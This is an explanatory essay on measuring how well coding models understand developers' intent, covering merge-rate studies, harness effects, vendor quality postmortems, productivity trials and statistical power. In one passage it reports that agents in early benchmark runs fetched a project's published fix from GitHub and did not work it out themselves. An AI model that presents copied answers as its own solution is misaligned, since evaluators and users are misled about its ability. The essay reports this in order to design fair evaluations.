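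Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua searched public GitHub projects for these lines and found 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and never named Fable. During the suspension, about three-quarters of the 297 developers' pull requests named Opus 4.8. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

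If the affected developers' merge rate fell during the suspension, losing Fable might be the cause, but so might a holiday or a fault at GitHub. The control group's merge rate shows how much would probably have changed anyway. Subtracting the control group's change from the affected group's is called a difference-in-differences estimate. With invented merge rates:

| Group | Fable available | Fable suspended | Fable back |
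|---|---|---|---|
| Fable users | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Opus 4.8 users | 92% | 91% | 92% |

The Fable users' merge rate was 3 points higher before the suspension than during it, and the control group's was 1 point higher. Subtracting the control group's difference from the Fable users' leaves 2 points. After Fable's return, the same subtraction gives $2 - 1 = 1$ point. The average of the two results, 1.5 points, is the estimated effect of having access to the model.

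Hua's version does this for individual pull requests. In simplified notation:

$$M = a_{\text{developer}} + d_{\text{day}} + b_{\text{before}} B + b_{\text{first}} F + b_{\text{back}} R + e$$

$M$ is 1 if the project merged the pull request within a week, and 0 otherwise. The term $a$ accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, $d$ accounts for whatever affected everyone on a given day, and $e$ is the unexplained remainder. The terms $B$, $F$ and $R$ mark the affected group's pull requests from before Fable's release, its first three days and the two weeks after its return. Each $b$ compares one of these periods with the suspension. The estimated effect of access is $(b_{\text{first}} + b_{\text{back}})/2$.

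Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval -1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with a slight fall, no effect or a modest rise.

The method assumes that, without the suspension, both groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way. Hua tested this by comparing the suspension with the weeks before Fable's release. Nobody had Fable in either period, so the difference should be about zero. It was -2.6 points, with an interval from -6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger than the effect Hua was trying to detect.

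The 1.4 figure also includes many pull requests that did not involve Fable, since developers did not use it for everything. For pull requests that did use Fable, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from -2.6 to +8.0. Only about 8 per cent of this group's pull requests went unmerged, so a gain of 2.7 points would eliminate about a third of the failures. The suspension alone is too short, and its data too noisy, to rule out a gain of that size.

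### Five upgrades, no rise in merges

Hua's second analysis is more precise. It follows 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model when it came out, and compares their merge rates in the week before and the week after the release.

| Upgrade | SWE-Bench Pro score | Developers | Change in merge rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4 to 64.3 | 115 | -4.1 (-9.7 to +1.6) |
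| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3 to 69.2 | 113 | -0.1 (-1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2 to 79.2 | 404 | -0.8 (-2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2 to 89.9 | 458 | -1.7 (-5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2 to 81.3 | 118 | -3.5 (-7.8 to +0.9) |

The benchmark gains range from about 5 to 18 points, but the combined change in the merge rate was -0.9 points, with an interval from -1.9 to +0.2. Developers who switched models had 2.4 per cent more pull requests merged per week than developers who kept their old model, but the interval, from -4.9 to +10.2 per cent, includes zero. The share of pull requests that failed an automated check stayed about the same.

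These developers chose to switch, so this part of the study isn't a natural experiment. It also covers only the first week with each new model, when people were still using prompts and project files they had adjusted to the old one. That could have mattered most for Opus 4.7, since that was the model Anthropic had told users to revise their prompts for. A fault in Claude Code that week may also have lowered the Opus 4.7 result.

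Hua suspects that the older models could already do most of what developers ask for, so the hard problems that separate models on SWE-Bench Pro would seldom come up. Hua notes that the length of pull request descriptions and the share of new features hardly changed after the upgrades, which suggests that developers didn't give the new models harder work.

### Why a flat merge rate can hide fewer corrections

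In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch got about 95 per cent of their pull requests merged within seven days, which left the merge rate little room to rise. Most of them had every one merged, so their rate could only stay level or fall.

Hua looked for outcomes with more room to improve. Only about three-quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share did not change after the upgrades. Among developers with at least one unmerged pull request in the previous week, the change in merge rate was 1.3 points less favourable for those who switched than for those who did not. The interval runs from -6.9 to +4.3 points, so a useful improvement for this group remains possible.

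The person who merged the code was nearly always the person who had asked for it. Hua found that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension analysis, 95 per cent were merged by their own authors. In 90 per cent, no other account had approved the change. The typical pull request stayed open for less than half an hour. METR's maintainers, by contrast, were judging other people's code, and they rejected about half of what passed the tests.

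When developers merge their own pull requests, the merge is some evidence that the agent understood their intent, because they know what the request meant. But if the agent misunderstands, the developer usually corrects it during the session and opens the pull request only when the code is acceptable. The merge rate then mostly reflects the developer's standards, whichever model wrote the code.

Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests in a week and merges 19 of them, whichever of two models she uses. Before opening the pull requests, she sends 20 corrections to one model or 60 to the other. Her merge rate is 95 per cent with both, but at three minutes per correction, the second model takes her two extra hours, which she will certainly notice. Hua's measure of time to merge would also leave out those hours, because it starts when the pull request opens.

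The saved time might show up in the number of merged pull requests. If she still worked 40 hours and spent the extra two on similar tasks, she would finish about 5 per cent more, which is within Hua's interval for weekly merges. She might equally read the code more carefully or go home earlier, in which case the number would not rise. The SWE-chat logs suggest this could happen in practice, since users pushed back after almost half of Claude Code's turns, yet most sessions ended with an acceptable result.

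The study covers a small part of coding work. Only about 1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, although pull requests that do are merged about as often as the rest. All the models were Claude models, because no comparable suspension affected another company's models. So the study is good evidence that, for existing Claude users, a higher benchmark score need not mean more merged work, but it can't show whether Claude or GPT models need more correcting.

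### The slow return to Fable 5

In the study, 82.3 per cent of the affected developers' pull requests named Fable 5 in its first three days, but only 26.9 per cent did in the two weeks after it came back. The drop looks like evidence that Fable didn't understand these developers much better than Opus 4.8 did, since they might have been expected to return quickly if it had.

The first percentage was bound to be high because Hua selected the group for having used Fable in those three days. Some of them were probably just trying out a new model. The second percentage is misleadingly low because another 33.7 per cent of the pull requests after Fable's return credited Claude without naming a model. Most of those came from one developer with a custom footer. Among pull requests that named a model, Fable's share was about 41 per cent.

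When Anthropic restored access, developers also faced a new limit: subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable before paying extra. Anthropic had planned to end that arrangement on 7 July, but Willison reports that it extended the arrangement to 19 July, so it covered the whole of Hua's final period. Anthropic also released Sonnet 5 the day before Fable came back, which gave people another model to try.

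Fable had also changed, because Anthropic had added a safety classifier that blocks more requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging work more often. When it blocked a request in Claude Code, the user got Opus 4.8 instead. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the restored version scored 54.8 per cent on Mercor's own software benchmark, about 10 points below its June result but 9.5 points above Opus 4.8. Counts of pull requests can't show whether a developer who stayed with Opus preferred how it worked, had run out of allowance, or had grown tired of blocked requests.

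### Ranking agents by accepted pull requests

Merge rates also seem to offer a way to compare products from different companies. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five agents, opened between December 2024 and July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% |
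| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% |

Overall acceptance was 69 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent in Hua's data. One likely reason is that Pinna and colleagues kept only pull requests on which somebody other than the creator had commented or left a review. This excludes many of the pull requests that their creators quickly merged themselves, which make up much of Hua's sample. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compares the same five agents and reports an acceptance rate of 45 per cent for Copilot, so the choice of pull requests can affect acceptance rates more than most of the differences between agents do.

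Acceptance also varied with the kind of work. Projects accepted 82.1 per cent of documentation changes but only 66.1 per cent of new features. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate of the five for new features, at 72.6 per cent, but ranked third overall. New features made up more than half of its pull requests.

Pinna and colleagues compared the agents separately for each kind of task. With 64 comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so they counted a difference as real only if its p-value was below $0.05/64$, or about 0.0008. Six comparisons met that standard, five of them on bug fixes. The largest difference was between Codex, with 83.0 per cent of its fixes accepted, and Devin, with 45.6 per cent. None of the six involved Claude Code, which had too few pull requests for a reliable comparison.

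Comparing agents within each type of task does not control for differences in their users or projects. Copilot's pull requests received 4.94 reviews on average, and Codex's received 1.39. Perhaps Copilot's work needed more scrutiny, or its users belonged to projects with stricter rules. If one agent's pull requests go mainly to a project that merges nearly everything, that agent will look better than an equally good agent whose users submit to a stricter project. The rankings also compare whole products, not the models inside them.

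Hua uses 8,686 pull requests that named either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 on seven Wednesdays in July and August to show how much users and projects can distort a ranking. Negative figures mean that projects merged Fable's pull requests less often than Opus's.

| What the comparison holds constant | Fable 5 minus Opus 4.8, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | -2.6 (-4.6 to -0.5) |
| The day | -2.3 (-4.2 to -0.3) |
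| The developer | -2.1 (-4.9 to +0.6) |
| The developer and the project | -0.9 (-3.5 to +1.7) |

A leaderboard based on the first row would rank Opus 4.8 above Fable 5 with apparent statistical confidence. Most of that lead disappears when the comparison is limited to the same developer working on the same project. Even the last row can't correct for how developers divide their work between models. A developer who saves the hardest jobs for Fable 5 because they trust it more will lower its merge rate.

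## Software settings, faults and expectations as other explanations

Even when one developer compares two models on the same project, the models may run in different harnesses, at different settings, or in a week when one company's servers have a fault. The developer also has existing opinions about both models and may write prompts that suit only one of them. Any of these can make a model seem better at understanding intent when it isn't.

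### The same model in different harnesses

Running the same agent twice can produce different scores, so Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effects of switching the harness or model with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, rerunning the same setup typically turned a pass into a fail, or the reverse, on 13 per cent of tasks. Switching the harness also changed the result on 13 per cent, while switching the model changed it on 26 per cent.

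No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, therefore gave it no visible advantage on these tasks. Agents running the same model also edited mostly the same files in every harness.

The exceptions were particular pairings of model and harness. Over 445 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, likely because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Hitting the limit ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. A programmer who tried only Qwen in OpenCode might conclude that the model tends to stop before finishing a job. But on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

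Other experiments also find that the model and harness have modest effects on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three harnesses. The task explained 32 per cent of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. Users can therefore learn very little about the model or the harness from a single success or failure.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but how the agents failed depended on the harness. The two models stopped at a plausible but wrong solution a combined 14 times in OpenHands and never in Goose, where they usually stopped without a solution instead. Users could easily mistake this for a difference in the models' honesty.

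Some studies report much larger gaps. Liu and Han cite one in which the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one of the harnesses scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one, so part of the gap came from how well the researchers connected each harness.

The harness matters more when the model's context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) restricted a model to 20,480 tokens of context, far less than leading commercial models offer. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with the second version, up from 43 with the first.

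All these experiments count passed tests, but the habits that users call understanding seem to depend on the harness more than test results do. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked questions far more often in Codex than in OpenCode, and in TiGanEval, changing only the system prompt helped models meet many more requirements. The same model could therefore score equally well on SWE-bench in two harnesses and still give users quite different impressions.

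### Settings, prompts and files

The effect of a setting can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its success rate on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. With so few tasks, even the 11-point fall could be due to chance.

The length of a coding agent's standing instructions seems to have little effect on whether its code passes tests. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Their average success rates over four models and more than 400 tasks differed by 0.2 percentage points.

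Access to files can greatly affect how insightful a model seems. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the internet, and in 71 per cent of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the project's published fix from GitHub. A user who saw only the finished code might have thought the model had worked out the fix itself. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

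Project instruction files can bias a comparison in the same way. If a team has maintained a CLAUDE.md file for a year and then tries Codex without an equivalent AGENTS.md, Codex has to guess the conventions that Claude Code was given.

### The faults of August and September 2025

Sometimes a model gets worse because of the computers that run it. In August 2025, Claude users began to report poor and inconsistent answers. Some found Thai or Chinese characters in English text, or syntax errors in code. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults:

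- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context window. The error touched 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first, and 16 per cent at its peak on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
- From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which produced the stray characters.
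- Also on 25 August, a software update exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token from consideration.

Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September, 30 days after the misrouting began, and finished the remaining repairs later that month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users whose detailed reports helped isolate the bugs.

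The faults affected some users more than others. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, after which their next messages were likely to go there too. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Two colleagues could therefore have disagreed about Sonnet 4 that month while each accurately described their own experience.

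### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The next documented decline came from the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes several weeks of complaints to three changes. These changes did not affect developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

| Change | Dates | Symptom | What the evaluations showed |
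|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | Nothing at first |
| A limit on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Poorer code | Nothing in weeks of testing, then a 3 per cent drop on one broader test |

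Losing the model's earlier reasoning would feel most like a failure of understanding. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save money, Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, but Claude Code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. A developer who came back from lunch would find an agent that still had the files and instructions but no longer had a record of why it was doing the work.

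Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

The length limit was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final response. Anthropic introduced it on the same day as Claude Opus 4.7, so people who tried the new model in Claude Code during its first four days were judging it under that limit. A 100-word message leaves little room to explain an assumption or admit that something remains untested, and the small 3 per cent drop in the coding score wouldn't reflect that.

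Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at chip maker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. One complained that the company had admitted the problem only on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anyone who switched that day would have compared a new model with their memory of a faulty harness.

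In both episodes, users noticed a real decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. Their impressions were good evidence of a change but not of its cause, because a lower setting, a deleted history and a weaker model can all look alike to users.

### Complaints without one large cause

In autumn 2025, users increasingly complained that OpenAI's Codex had got worse around the launch of the gpt-5-codex model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault after a week of full-time investigation.

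The team did find smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions had grown long enough for the harness to replace the history with a summary, and results in tests got worse with each summary. Users had also connected more outside tools, although the team recommends simple setups. As a developer's project and conversations grew, results could therefore get worse in a way that looked like a change in the model.

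Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about an exception, a botched upgrade that made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Programmers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

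The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2 to 39 per cent). A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes when they could use it, but they believed it had taken 80.

A follow-up by METR (2026) suggests that AI now speeds developers up rather than slowing them down. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without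 AI. It believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected.

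The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that programmers misjudge the difference between two models. But if they can be wrong about the direction of a 19 per cent change after weeks of work, their sense that one model saves them more time than another should be checked against measured times.

### What a model's name does

A model's name may shape what users expect of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. A page introduced the model under its own name or that of a stronger or weaker model from the same company. Each participant then worked with the model to create an image, write a job enquiry and invent funny acronyms.

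Before using the model, people who had seen a name that was too grand rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had seen one that was too modest rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though two-thirds of the first group were using the weakest models and two-thirds of the second were using the strongest. The groups differed in this way because no name could be too grand for the best model or too modest for the worst.

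The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, not on the name. Changes in their ratings were linked to whether the model had met expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but had no detectable connection with the quality of their work.

Names also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people who expected a weaker model sent fewer, longer and more collaborative messages, while those who expected a stronger one gave more orders and submitted answers closer to the model's wording. Programmers who expect a model to understand them may likewise explain less of what they want and accept more of its output.

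The result may not carry over fully to coding, where a failed test can quickly correct a false impression. The introductory page also showed ability scores and a release year, so the name accounted for only part of the effect. Still, each false name came from the same company as the real model, and company loyalty could add to the bias when users compare models from different companies.

Names also influence language models that act as judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that these models rated texts 8 to 10 percentage points more informative when the texts were falsely labeled as their own. The names therefore need to be hidden even when no people are judging.

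### Prompts that suit the familiar model

Users also learn how to talk to the model they have. Wang and colleagues argue that users do most of the adapting today, by learning to phrase requests in ways agents understand. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of recorded programming sessions, describes a developer who rewrote the system instructions after the model ignored them. Another developer divided the work between an OpenAI model and a Claude model according to what he thought each did well.

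*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) gives an idea of how much tailoring prompts to a model matters, though for images rather than code. People tried to reproduce an image with either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and those with the newer model got closer. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of that improvement. The other 48 per cent came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

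A developer who pastes old prompts into a new coding model may miss part of its benefit in the same way. A developer who is curious about the new model may also explain the task more carefully than usual, which would bias the comparison in the new model's favor.

### A comparison that isolates the model

To compare fairly how well two models understand its requests, a team has to account for software settings, faults and users' expectations.

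A comparison of the two models begins by collecting real requests as colleagues originally typed them, including the vague ones. The requests should date from before the team used either model, or come in equal numbers from sessions with each, so that the wording favours neither. Before anyone sees a result, the person who made each request writes down what they wanted, what they would have accepted and which limits applied. Testing a second, fully specified version of some requests shows whether a model could do the work when given complete instructions.

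Both models then start from the same saved copy of the project, in the same harness, with the same permissions and system prompt. If the project has already published a solution, the team blocks access to it. Reasoning settings are harder to match, because "high" may mean different things at different companies. The team can give both models the same limit on time or cost, or use each company's default and accept that it is comparing defaults.

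Testing the models in the same harness rules out differences between harnesses as an explanation, but that harness may still suit one model better. Repeating part of the comparison in another harness would show whether it does. The team should also alternate between the models over several weeks, so that a few days of server trouble at one company don't decide the result.

When a model asks a question, the person who wrote the request answers from the notes written beforehand. That person later judges the two results in random order, with the models' names and any identifying lines in the code removed. Since a familiar style can also reveal a model, the person should guess which model produced each result after judging them. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the comparison was not blind.

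The author chooses the result they prefer overall and scores each ability separately:

| Ability | What to record |
|---|---|
| Inferring unstated needs | The share of unstated requirements that the first delivery meets |
| Obeying stated limits | Each limit in the request or the project files that the agent broke |
| Asking at the right time | Questions that the project could have answered, and necessary questions that the agent never asked |
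| Staying in scope | Changes that the author would remove before merging |
| Reporting truthfully | Statements about the work that the code or the tool output contradicts |

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the author prefers model A in 13 of 20 pairs. That looks convincing, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a quarter of the time:

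$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=13}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.26$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the equal chance that model B could have won 13. With 20 pairs, a model needs 15 wins to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even if the author truly prefers A 60 per cent of the time, a test this small detects the preference only about one time in eight.

To detect a true preference $p$ four times in five, the number of pairs has to be about

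$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the wish to succeed four times in five.

| True preference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | about 47 |
| 60 to 40 | about 194 |
| 55 to 45 | about 780 |

An observed preference of 57 per cent is significant with 190 votes. Reliably detecting a true preference of that size would take about 400 pairs, because chance will often make the observed preference smaller than the true one.

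Ties raise the number further. If the author has no preference in a quarter of cases, getting 194 useful pairs takes about 260 tasks. Testing five abilities separately also gives five chances of a false result. Lowering the significance threshold for each test from 5 to 1 per cent would guard against that, but detecting a 60 to 40 difference would then require about 290 useful pairs.

A developer who judged one pair per working day would need about nine months to judge 194 pairs, and both companies would probably have replaced their models by then. Ten colleagues could finish in a month, but their combined results would measure the team's average preference, which may not match any one developer's.
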